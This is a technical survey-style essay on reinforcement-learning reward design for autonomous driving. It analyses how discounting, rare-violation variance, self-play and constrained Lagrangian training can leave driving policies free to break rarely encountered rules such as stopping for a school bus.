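These scores are weak evidence of how well CaRL follows unusual rules. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the CARLA routes on which Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL involve fairly simple driving. CaRL also receives the exact positions of vehicles and the state of traffic lights from the simulator, so it never has to recognise them. In nuPlan, CaRL's reward did not cover red lights or stop signs, because nuPlan's score ignores them and its recordings often show the human driver running them, partly because of labelling errors.

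### The price that remains

Even if a collision ends the episode, the policy can still trade it off against progress. The collision lowers the policy's expected return by V + T, where V is the discounted reward it could otherwise have expected to earn and T is the terminal penalty.

Suppose the car reaches an obstruction that it ought to wait behind, but the reward doesn't include the rule that says so. CaRL's list of penalties, for instance, has none for passing a stopped school bus. If the car waits for n steps, the value of the remaining route shrinks to γⁿV, where γ is the discount factor. If it goes at once and crashes with probability q, it can expect (1 − q)V − qT. Going has the higher value whenever:

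q < V(1 − γⁿ) / (V + T)

For example, with V = 50, T = 1, γ = 0.999 and a wait of 300 steps (thirty seconds), waiting reduces the value from 50 to 37. Going is therefore better as long as the risk of a crash is below 13/51, or about 25 per cent.

CaRL's actual discount factor is 0.99, which discounts future reward much more steeply. It also lowers V to about 4.6 at CaRL's average speed on a 1 km training route, even with half the route left. For the same thirty-second wait, the break-even risk would be about 78 per cent.

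CaRL doesn't necessarily take such risks, because a trained policy often has a third option, such as edging past slowly, and the formula applies only where the reward omits the rule. The calculation does show that the pressure to move comes from discounting. Jaeger and colleagues gave no reward for arriving sooner because discounting already penalises delay. With γ = 0.9999 and V = 50, the break-even risk would drop to about 3 per cent, and with no discounting it would be zero. But removing the discount has a drawback, since most researchers use it to help deep networks learn.

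If breaking the rule does end the episode, the planner loses V + T for certain by passing the obstruction, but only V(1 − γⁿ) by waiting. The second loss is always smaller, so the best policy is to wait, provided that the training software detects every violation.

CaRL's 90-second limit creates an exception. A car that has to stand still for longer loses the rest of its route, just as if it had run a stop sign. In the first example, if the obstruction lasts two minutes and passing it carries no penalty, going has a higher expected reward than waiting unless the risk of a crash exceeds 98 per cent. The limit is useful for ending episodes in which the car is stuck, but it also ends those in which the car has a long, lawful wait.

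With T = 1, a crash loses 51 points when V is 50 but only 3 points near the destination, when V is 2. Waiting also loses fewer points there, so the car has no extra incentive to hurry past an obstruction. But it has more incentive to take risks that bring a fixed gain. Suppose that squeezing past a parked van within the lane saves half a point compared with using five metres of the opposing lane. That saving outweighs a crash risk of up to 1 per cent in the middle of the route and up to 17 per cent near the end.

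Jaeger and colleagues ran into a similar problem in nuPlan. Its scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a crash after finishing would not have reduced the reward. They found that policies drove aggressively to make early progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They therefore added a bonus for every step the car survived, worth 60 of the 100 available points, so that a crash always reduced the reward.

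### Fine-tuning on a benchmark's score

When developers fine-tune a large driving model by reinforcement learning, many now use a benchmark's score as the reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists two such scores, PDMS and its extended version EPDMS, which both come from the NAVSIM benchmark. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training on EPDMS as "in the spirit of CaRL", and the simpler PDMS has a similar structure:

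PDMS = NC · DAC · (5/12 · EP + 7/12 · B)

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, and EP how much progress it makes. B combines comfort with time to collision, which measures how close the car comes to hitting something. Each score runs from 0 to 1, though papers usually report them out of 100.

As in nuPlan's score, a collision cuts the score for the whole scene to zero. Extra progress in other scenes can still make up for it, because training maximises the average. Suppose bolder driving raises ego progress (EP) by 0.05 in every scene, which lifts a typical score from 0.90 to about 0.92. The bolder policy still has the higher average if it causes new collisions in fewer than about 2.3 per cent of scenes.

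In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) used PDMS alone to fine-tune a planner based on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The planner's progress score rose from 81.7 to 88.8, but it collided and left the road more often, and its PDMS fell from 87.8 to 85.7. Because PDMS itself fell, the planner's behavior was not a way of gaming the score. Ye and colleagues explain that progress was the easiest part of the score to improve, so training first made the planner drive more aggressively and began to repair its safety only later.

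A second stage then cut the planning reward to zero for any collision or departure from the road, and otherwise gave the planner more reward for ending up near the human driver's position. This raised PDMS to 91.8, compared with 90.2 for the same planner under its original training, which had put safety first. But the planner was still slightly worse on all three safety measures than under the original training. It scored 98.6 against 98.9 for collisions, 97.3 against 97.7 for staying on the road and 95.5 against 96.6 for time to collision. Progress rose by five points, which more than made up for these losses in the total.

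*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same trade-off within the training algorithm. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several paths for one scene, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely. Training can therefore favour a path that comes closer to another vehicle if it makes enough extra progress. If every path in the group crashes, comparing them does not reliably guide the planner towards safety.

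Zhang and colleagues never give positive credit to a path that collides or leaves the road. A safe path gets positive credit only if no other safe path in the group is at least as good on progress, time to collision and comfort, and better on at least one of them. They also set a minimum for progress, because otherwise the policy could improve its time to collision by slowing down.

The test covered 658 scenes in which the starting policy had failed in all five attempts. Ordinary GRPO fixed 367 of them and the full method fixed 440. The full method also used different training examples and further rounds of refinement, so the new credit rule may not account for the whole gain.

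A score can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes in a Waymo benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The benchmark checks positions only at three and five seconds, so a path could stray between those times without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a model could learn to copy whichever rated path is easiest. The researchers closed both loopholes before training by checking positions once per second and combining the ratings with fixed weights.

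To cover what the score leaves out, *DriveReward* (2026) trains a separate model to judge driving, including whether it is legal, and adds these judgements to rule-based rewards. Several planners became safer as a result, with a small loss of efficiency.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) found a more serious gap in PDMS. It checked which sampled paths GRPO would reinforce in 300 hazardous scenes, such as ones with a pedestrian in the car's path. PDMS often rewarded plans that led straight into the pedestrian, because the simulated car did not follow the plan exactly and missed the person or only grazed them from the side. The researchers did not train a model on these scenes, so they did not show a planner learning to exploit the flaw. But they concluded that adding such scenes to the training data would be unlikely to teach the model to react properly, because the model rarely sampled a safe path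 that scored above the average.

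## Why rare violations teach a policy so little

A designer can set the right penalty for a violation and still get a policy that ignores the penalty. Training software can't calculate expected reward exactly, so it uses an estimate from sampled episodes. If a violation is rare, most samples won't include one, so the penalty usually has no effect on the estimate.

### The variance of a large penalty

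Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the problem with the example of an overtaking manoeuvre. An episode without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes. An episode with an accident, which has probability p, earns −r. Accidents therefore lower the expected return by pr. If p is one in a million and r is 1,000, the reduction is 0.001 per episode, far less than the 0.2 a policy might gain by overtaking more boldly. For accidents to count as much as ordinary rewards, r has to be at least about 1/p, which here is a million.

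A penalty of that size makes the return R extremely variable:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

With r = 1/p, the variance is about 1/p, or a million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000. By comparison, the returns of accident-free episodes differ by at most 2.

Suppose the software averages 10,000 episodes before each update of the network. About 99 batches in 100 contain no accident, so the penalty has no effect on them. In the remaining batch, a single accident lowers the average return by 100, although the expected loss is 1. The errors cancel out over enough batches, but estimating the average to within about 0.1 takes 100 million episodes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered an accident probability of one in a billion, which would take a thousand times as many episodes.

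Less strict targets have the same problem. If a successful trip earns 10, Knox and colleagues' test requires a crash penalty of about 150,000 for a target of one crash in 10,000 trips. At that crash rate, the penalty gives per-trip returns a standard deviation of about 1,500.

Engineers often reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which the software has to do from the same erratic returns. They also point out that if an accident happens with probability p in each episode, a learner needs 1/p episodes on average to see one.

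Rare violations teach a policy least when the accident itself is the only warning. *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes a penalty that starts when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle and grows as the gap closes, so the policy also learns from near misses. The graded penalty led to fewer failures than a flat penalty for each collision or departure from the road. Some rules have fewer near misses to penalise, since a car waiting at a stop arm either stays or goes.

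### Taking the constraint out of training

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the planner, so they split the policy in two. The learned half outputs what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle marking whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The other half is not learned. It converts the desires into penalties, such as one for arriving less than half a second after a vehicle that should go first, and searches for the path with the lowest total penalty that satisfies the hard constraints. These constraints forbid the car from leaving the road or coming close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time.

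The policy no longer has to learn from rare accidents, because the rule against them is already in the code. The same three researchers later developed this idea into a formal model of safe distances.

They demonstrated the split on a stretch of road where traffic from both sides has to merge and cross over, but they used proprietary software and did not compare their method with others. Like other checks of this kind, the search depends on the accuracy of its inputs, which here are the predicted positions of other vehicles.

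### How averaging drowns out a rare signal

Training software updates a network by computing a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the reward, and averaging it over a batch. A progress reward contributes to that average at almost every step, while the penalty for a rarely broken rule does so in only a handful of episodes.

Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a stopped school bus, and each update averages over 1,000 episodes. About nine in ten updates then include no bus. The rest usually include one episode that tests the rule about stopping for school buses, and 999 that mostly reward the car for making progress along its route. The policy uses the same weights in all these situations, so the ordinary updates can partly undo what it learned from the bus episode.

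A bigger penalty helps only up to a point. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL with PPO, an algorithm that keeps learning stable by limiting how far the policy can change in each round of training. A penalty of 1,000,000 therefore can't move the policy 1,000 times as far as a penalty of 1,000.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) compares two estimates of the gradient. The first averages over all the data, while the second counts only the safety-critical events and sets everything else to zero. If ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, both estimates are correct on average. If gradients are also about as large in ordinary data as in critical data, the first estimate has at least 1/P times the variance of the second, where P is the share of critical events. If critical events make up a millionth of the data, the first estimate therefore has at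 least a million times the variance of the second.

The first condition holds for software that learns to cause crashes for testing, which is Liu and Feng's example. It doesn't hold for a planner with a progress reward, because ordinary driving then moves the weights in its own direction. So the planner's developers can't simply discard the ordinary data.

Liu and Feng add that the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer critical events to learn from. They note that methods for rebalancing uneven data usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1.

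### Imitating drivers in rare situations

Imitation learning has no penalties to set wrongly, but it also learns little from rare cases. It typically maximises the average log-probability that the policy gives to the human driver's action. Suppose stopped school buses appear in one example in 100,000, and the policy gives the right action there a probability of 1 per cent instead of 99. The average falls by ln(99)/100,000, or about 0.00005. The policy can make up for that by giving the driver's action a probability 0.005 per cent higher, in relative terms, in every other example. A dangerous mistake also lowers the average no more than a harmless one that reduces the probability of the driver's action by the same factor.

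The few examples that exist may show bad driving. If 20 of 200 recorded drivers went past the bus, a policy that imitates them perfectly will go past it one time in ten. Developers can filter poor driving out of the data for a common manoeuvre and still have plenty left, but they may have too few examples of a rare one to do this.

Small errors also compound, as they did for the network that Dauner and colleagues observed driving off the road. A car that creeps forward while waiting may end up level with the front of the bus. In nearly every recording of a car in that position, the car is driving past the bus, so the policy is most likely to keep going.

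A policy may also learn a cue that usually accompanies the right action instead of the reason for that action. In a queue at a red light, most drivers set off just after the car ahead does, so a network can predict their behaviour well without using the state of the light. This shortcut fails when the car ahead runs the red. It could also fail behind a stopped school bus if another driver pulls out to pass. *Imitation Is Not Enough* argues that reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to such false correlations because the policy learns from the results of its own actions. But the policy can unlearn this shortcut only if training includes a car ahead that breaks the rule and a penalty for following it.

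### Adding rewards and harder scenes

The Waymo and Google researchers behind that 2022 paper combined the two kinds of learning by maximising

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the discounted reward, the second is the log-probability of the human driver's action under the policy π, and λ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, but the reward mostly determines what it learns where they are scarce.

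The researchers also trained policies on difficult scenes. A separate classifier predicted which ten-second recordings would end in a collision or near miss if one of the company's planners drove the same scenes in simulation. It had learned from 5,600 recordings that people had labelled dangerous and 80,000 they had labelled safe. The researchers trained policies on all 6.4 million recordings, or only on the hardest 10 per cent or 1 per cent of a separate set. All figures in the table are percentages, and a failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

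| Method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes, trained on all | Failures in hardest 1%, trained on hardest 10% | Failures in all scenes, trained on hardest 10% | Progress relative to human driver, trained on hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 9.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98 |
| Imitation in simulation | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71 |
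| Combined | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88 |

Training on harder scenes helped every method, and the combined policy did best in the hardest scenes. Across the full range of scenes, imitation in simulation did about as well. The combined policy drove less distance than the imitators, so some of its advantage may come from driving more cautiously. A small progress reward recovered much of that distance without a large loss of safety, but a large one made the policy worse.

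Narrowing the training set further made plain imitation worse. The imitation policy trained on the hardest 1 per cent of the data failed in 6.9 per cent of all scenes, probably because it had only 40,000 examples to learn from.

For a rule such as stopping for a school bus, the bigger limitation is how the researchers defined difficulty. The classifier bases its ratings on collisions and near misses. If a car passes a stop arm without hitting anything, the classifier could rate the scene as easy, which would keep it out of the harder training sets. The researchers also attribute a few of the combined policy's remaining failures to the lack of a reward for obeying traffic rules.

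### Oversampling dangerous cases

A simulator that can produce dangerous cases on demand can greatly reduce the variance of the loss. Suppose it raises the accident rate from one in a million episodes to one in 1,000, and the software counts each accident at a thousandth of its weight. The effective penalty falls from 1,000,000 to 1,000, so the expected loss is still 1, but the variance falls from about a million to about 1,000. Without the reweighting, the policy would learn to drive as if accidents were a thousand times more common than they are, and might hardly move.

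Dense reinforcement learning, which Liu, Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further. According to *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a version of the method works as follows:

1. Start each episode in a critical state, meaning one from which a crash is possible.
2. Delete the uncritical states from the record.
3. Join up the critical states that remain.
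4. Pass the crash signal back along this shortened chain.

Liu and Feng report that the original method greatly reduces the variance of the gradient. But it trains the surrounding traffic, rather than the planner, to expose the planner's weaknesses. The crashes it finds could serve as training examples, but someone first has to define what counts as critical. A definition based on crashes would miss a stop-arm violation that causes no crash, as Waymo's classifier could.

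### Self-play on a massive scale

Self-play trains a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself, so dangerous situations arise as the copies interact and nobody has to list them in advance. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), with a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled up to 150 road users at a time and covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Over that distance, an event that happens once per million kilometres occurs about 1,600 times.

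Each road user had its own reward weights, to vary the traffic. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the flow. Up to 5 per cent occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked hard for no reason.

A filter also addressed gradient averaging directly. Most steps in ordinary traffic turn out just as the software expects, so it learns almost nothing from them. The filter discarded these steps, about 80 per cent of the total, which more than doubled the speed of training. But it treats a violation that the reward doesn't cover like any other step.

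Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. When an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one, cars in the far lane merged unreliably after 10 billion training steps and reliably after 100 billion. When every vehicle was set to put safety first, the finished policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. That figure comes from a simulation in which all the vehicles ran copies of the same policy, so it can't be compared with human crash rates.

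Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limited red lights in training to ten seconds. Discounting gives less weight to later rewards, so a policy can gain by running a long red light, but under this limit a car with a high penalty for running red lights never did. They report that the policy also handled the longer red lights in benchmarks. The limit worked around the incentive without removing it, and a school bus may keep traffic waiting for much longer than ten seconds.

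*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The two networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one studied more closely trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. That network scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, where Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99.

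The details of its failures are more informative than the scores:

- **Red lights.** The simulator charged a penalty for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 violations examined, the car went round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others came from a difference between the training simulator's definition of a violation and CARLA's.
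- **Stop lines.** The reward had no term for these, partly because most of Tartu's are give-way lines. In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction on a collision course. They never collided, but in 59 per cent of scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in just one scene.
- **Pedestrian crossings.** The policy stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting to cross. When a pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them 15 per cent of the time.

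A smaller network and less training may explain some of this, and Gigaflow itself rarely ran red lights even though its penalty seems to have been similar. The behavior at stop lines is harder to attribute to scale. Self-play teaches cars to avoid one another because they receive a penalty for every collision. It doesn't steer them toward the right-of-way rule in Estonian law when another arrangement avoids collisions equally well.

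### Long-tail training in 2026

Newer work tries to make self-play more varied and more like human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the share of test runs with an at-fault collision fell from 42.8 per cent with 10 training maps to 3.2 per cent with 10,000, with no further gain at 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, though adding three hours helped less. A little human data might also teach conventions that self-play does not reward, but half an hour of driving is unlikely to include rare situations such as a stopped school bus.

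*SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and motion models, whereas Gigaflow used one motion model for all of them. More realistic pedestrians could make crossings more useful for training, but the car would still need an incentive to stop for someone who is only waiting to cross.

Another approach is to train the policy to maximise the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. If training counts only the worst 5 per cent, a rare accident carries 20 times its usual weight. The researchers report a better balance of safety and efficiency than with established methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. But an accident still has to occur in training before it can carry any weight.

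Other researchers choose the training scenes more cleverly. *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) mentions a form of self-play in which a teacher program proposes difficult but solvable scenes, which made policies more robust in rare situations. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes adversarial training that draws its scenes from a library. Such methods can find the most useful scene in a library or simulator, but they can't add a kind of object that it lacks.

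To teach the school bus rule this way, developers would have to simulate a bus with a working stop arm, vary how long it waits, include drivers who pass it illegally, and penalize the policy for following them. That is feasible for a rule they already know about. For a combination nobody has thought of, they can only hope that self-play happens to produce it and that the reward already penalizes whatever the car does wrong there.

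## Training a policy under a violation budget

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces a fixed penalty with one that changes during training. The developer sets a limit on the average amount of violation, and the training software raises or lowers the penalty until the policy meets that limit. This can work for violations frequent enough to affect the average, but if a rule rarely applies, a policy can break it at every opportunity and still stay within the limit.

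### The constrained problem

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At every step the policy receives a reward r_t and, separately, a cost c_t, which is above zero only when something undesirable happens. Training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the cost budget. If each violation has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted (γ = 1), a budget of 0.01 allows one violation per 100 trips on average.

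Discounting loosens the same budget. If a violation thirty seconds into a trip keeps 5 per cent of its weight, as in the earlier example, a budget of 0.01 allows one such violation every five trips. The examples below leave out discounting.

### How training sets the price of a violation

The most common way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

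The Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of trips and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to get an estimate Ĵ_C of the expected cost.
3. Hold λ fixed and adjust the network to increase expected reward minus λ times expected cost.
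4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĵ_C − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose d is 0.01, η is 10 and λ is 2. If a batch of 1,000 trips contains 30 violations, the estimated cost is 0.03 and λ rises to 2.2. If the next batch contains five, λ falls to 2.15. If the cost stays below the budget for long enough, λ reaches zero and the policy trains on reward alone.

The multiplier λ tends to overshoot because it is a running total of past excesses over the budget. It keeps rising as long as violations exceed the budget, even if it is already high enough and the network has yet to adapt. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this lag in a small simulation. After about 382,000 practice runs, the multiplier passed the value at which the best policy changes, but the trained policy changed only after about 390,000, and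 the multiplier kept growing in the meantime. A driving policy trained this way would eventually become too cautious and stay so until enough trips under budget had lowered the multiplier. The gain from violations would then outweigh the penalty again, and the cycle would repeat.

Choosing the best multiplier λ outright in each round would not help. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so the best value is always zero or the highest one allowed. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a "bang-bang" response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and propose a method that avoids it.

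### Faster reactions to an overspent budget

PID control, a technique familiar from cruise control, makes the multiplier more responsive. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to constrained training in 2020. If e is the current excess, Ĵ_C − d, the multiplier becomes:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (change in e))

The ordinary method adjusts the penalty weight λ using only the integral term of PID control. Adding the proportional and derivative terms lets λ respond to the present excess over the budget and to whether that excess is growing or shrinking, which reduces overshoot. *CSPO* (2026) describes a version that also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause huge updates, but notes that PID control leaves more settings to tune.

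Those settings matter a great deal. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tests several values of K_D on two simulated robot tasks. On one task, the average cost was 35 with K_D at 1 and 121 with K_D at 0.001. On the other, setting K_D to 1 gave the highest cost of any value tested, 114, while setting it to 0.1 gave 68.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, applies the budget at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight. The algorithm approximates how reward and violations would change near the current policy. It then looks for the step that most increases reward while keeping predicted violations within budget and the new policy close to the old one. If that step fails a check against the recorded data, the algorithm shortens it and tries again.

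Barrier-style penalties begin to act before the policy exceeds the budget. One version adds a small multiple of log(d − J_C) to the objective. This term falls without limit as the expected cost approaches the budget, but training must start from a policy that is already within the budget. P3O, a related method, penalizes only cost above the budget, so training can start from any policy.

All these methods depend on the data containing enough violations. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tests P3O and two other constrained methods on a simulated racing task with a cost budget of 25. All three met the budget on the easiest level. On two levels with new hazards, all three exceeded it and earned almost no reward. P3O's cost reached 133 on one of those levels. CPO and the Lagrangian methods, with and without PID control, failed in the same way. Each run lasted only a million steps, so longer training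 might have helped.

### A rule that is broken every time, within budget

Suppose the budget is 0.01 violations per trip and a stopped school bus appears on one trip in 1,000. A policy that passes every bus commits 0.001 violations per trip, a tenth of the budget. Each update therefore changes the multiplier λ by η · (0.001 − 0.01), which is negative, so λ falls to zero and stays there. Passing a bus then carries no penalty and saves time, so training favours it.

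Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, state the general principle that the constraint is inactive while the expected cost is within the limit. In that case, their method, COX-Q, explores for reward alone.

Adding violations that occur more often doesn't solve the problem, because every violation carries the same penalty, λ. Suppose each trip also includes a stop sign, and the policy earns a point for each second it saves. Rolling through the stop sign saves 3 seconds, and passing a bus saves 40. If λ is between 3 and 40, the policy stops at every stop sign but still passes buses, so it averages 0.001 violations per trip and λ falls. If λ is below 3, the policy also rolls through every stop sign, so it averages 1.001 violations per trip and λ rises. λ therefore stays near 3, although it would have to exceed 40 to make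 the policy stop for buses.

Better training would not change this outcome, because passing every bus is the correct solution to the problem the developer stated. The policy with the highest reward under this budget uses 0.001 on passing every bus and the remaining 0.009 on rolling through 0.9 per cent of stop signs. The budget limits the number of violations, so the best policy commits those that save the most time.

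In practice, the cost estimate may be lower than the true cost. Developers often train a second network to predict future costs, and Li, Kooij and Spaan found that such networks underestimated rare costs early in training. They consider this the main bottleneck in tasks where costs are rare.

### Limits that a rare rule can't slip under

The simplest fix is to give each rule its own budget and multiplier. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a racing policy with one multiplier for how fast the car rotates and another for how much it slides sideways. Both can be measured at every moment, so recent averages are a good indication of whether the policy is keeping to those limits.

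The budget for school buses also has to be small. If the developer accepts one violation per 100 encounters, the limit per trip is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. A policy that passes every bus exceeds that limit by 0.00099. With a step size of 1, the multiplier would take about 40,000 updates to reach 40.

Limiting violations per encounter is easier. The same policy then averages 1 violation per encounter against a limit of 0.01, so the multiplier rises by 0.99 in the first update. That is enough to outweigh the time saved by passing buses, which averages only 0.04 seconds per trip. A much larger step size would have the same effect with the per-trip budget, but the developer would need to know how rare buses are to choose it.

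Counting encounters also makes compliance easier to measure. Estimating a violation rate to within about 10 per cent requires observing about 100 violations. That means 10 million ordinary trips at one violation per 100,000 trips, but only 10,000 simulated bus encounters at one violation per 100 encounters. But the developer has to list each kind of encounter in advance, and the training software has to recognise it.

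Separate limits can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car with a limit on total acceleration and a rule to brake for pedestrians. Sometimes the car couldn't brake hard enough without exceeding the acceleration limit. It collided in 14 per cent of runs when the two constraints had equal priority, and in none when braking for pedestrians ranked higher. With only the acceleration limit, it collided in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for the controller it had learned from.

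A state-wise constraint applies the limit to each situation instead of averaging over them. The multiplier becomes a function λ(s), usually a second network, which can penalize violations heavily beside a stopped bus and lightly on an empty road. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. The multiplier network may learn little about rare situations because training includes few examples of them. If no action can satisfy the limit in some state, the multiplier for that state keeps rising throughout training.

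An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within budget on every trip, with probability 1. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining budget to the policy's inputs and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out. A single violation adds 1 to the cost, so a budget of 0.01 rules out any violation, and 999 clean trips do not offset a violation on another. The penalty is finite in practice, so a large enough reward could still outweigh it, but it only has to exceed what the policy could gain on a single trip.

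Tail-risk constraints limit the average cost of the worst trips, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. For the policy that passes every bus, CVaR is 0.001/α when α is at least 0.001, so the policy exceeds a limit of 0.01 only if α is below 10 per cent. More common violations can also hide the failure to stop for buses. If 5 per cent of trips include a rolled stop sign of equal cost, these trips fill the worst 1 per cent whether or not the car stops for buses.

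The table applies each type of limit to the policy that passes every bus and commits no other violations.

| What the limit of 0.01 applies to | Value for this policy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over all trips | 0.001 | Yes |
| Average cost over the worst 25% of trips | 0.004 | Yes |
| Average cost over the worst 1% of trips | 0.1 | No |
| Average cost per bus encounter | 1 | No |
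| Expected cost in each state | 1 beside a stopped bus | No |
| Total cost of every single trip | 1 on one trip in 1,000 | No |

### What the duality theorem guarantees

Lagrangian training replaces the constrained problem with a search for the penalty weight λ that minimizes the highest value of L any policy can reach. This minimum is never below the best return a policy can achieve within the budget, but it may be higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is above zero, no λ reproduces the constrained problem exactly.

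*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and violations are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every budget. Nonconvex problems like this one often have a gap. The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and violations are a weighted average of theirs. A graph of the best reward for each budget is therefore concave, with no dents that a search over penalty weights would miss.

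The theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. Paternain and colleagues point out that many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action, so they aren't flexible enough to meet this condition.

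They tested the result on a small grid with two bridges to a goal. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When the software found the exact best policy for each violation penalty, the gap nearly disappeared. With approximate updates, the gap shrank more slowly and would settle only near zero. When the policy had to treat each large block of the grid as one location, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful route.

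Even with no gap, training may not produce a policy that satisfies the constraints. The same four researchers showed this two years later with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step meets both requirements exactly. But unless the weights on the two requirements both equal 1, the highest-scoring policy fails at least one of them. When both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same, so knowing the right weights doesn't help choose a policy.

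The stop sign example has the same problem. At a penalty of exactly 3, stopping and rolling through are equally good, and the constrained solution is a precise mixture of the two. Training instead swings between a policy that always stops and one that never does. The violations averaged over training may match the budget, but the car receives a single version of the network, which will roll through every stop sign if engineers stop training at the wrong moment.

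Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the multiplier as an input and continuing to update it while the policy is in use. They prove that the long-run average then satisfies the constraints. On a road, however, a series of trips without violations would lower the multiplier until the car started to roll through stop signs again. A guarantee about the average might suit a limit on energy use, but few people would accept it for a traffic rule.

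The gap can also rise above zero if the developer wants the limit to hold across a range of possible environments, for instance because the simulator doesn't quite match the road. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is zero when the model is known exactly but above zero when it is uncertain.

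### Violations left after training in driving tests

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a limit on expected cost suits driving poorly because it leaves the probability of unsafe states too high, particularly during training. They kept that limit and added a short-term one, which requires the car's next few states to stay clear of danger. A network estimates whether they do, and each limit has its own multiplier. They report more successful drives in the MetaDrive simulator than with earlier methods. Their definition of danger uses speed, heading and time to collision, so it wouldn't cover a car that slowly passes a school bus's stop arm.

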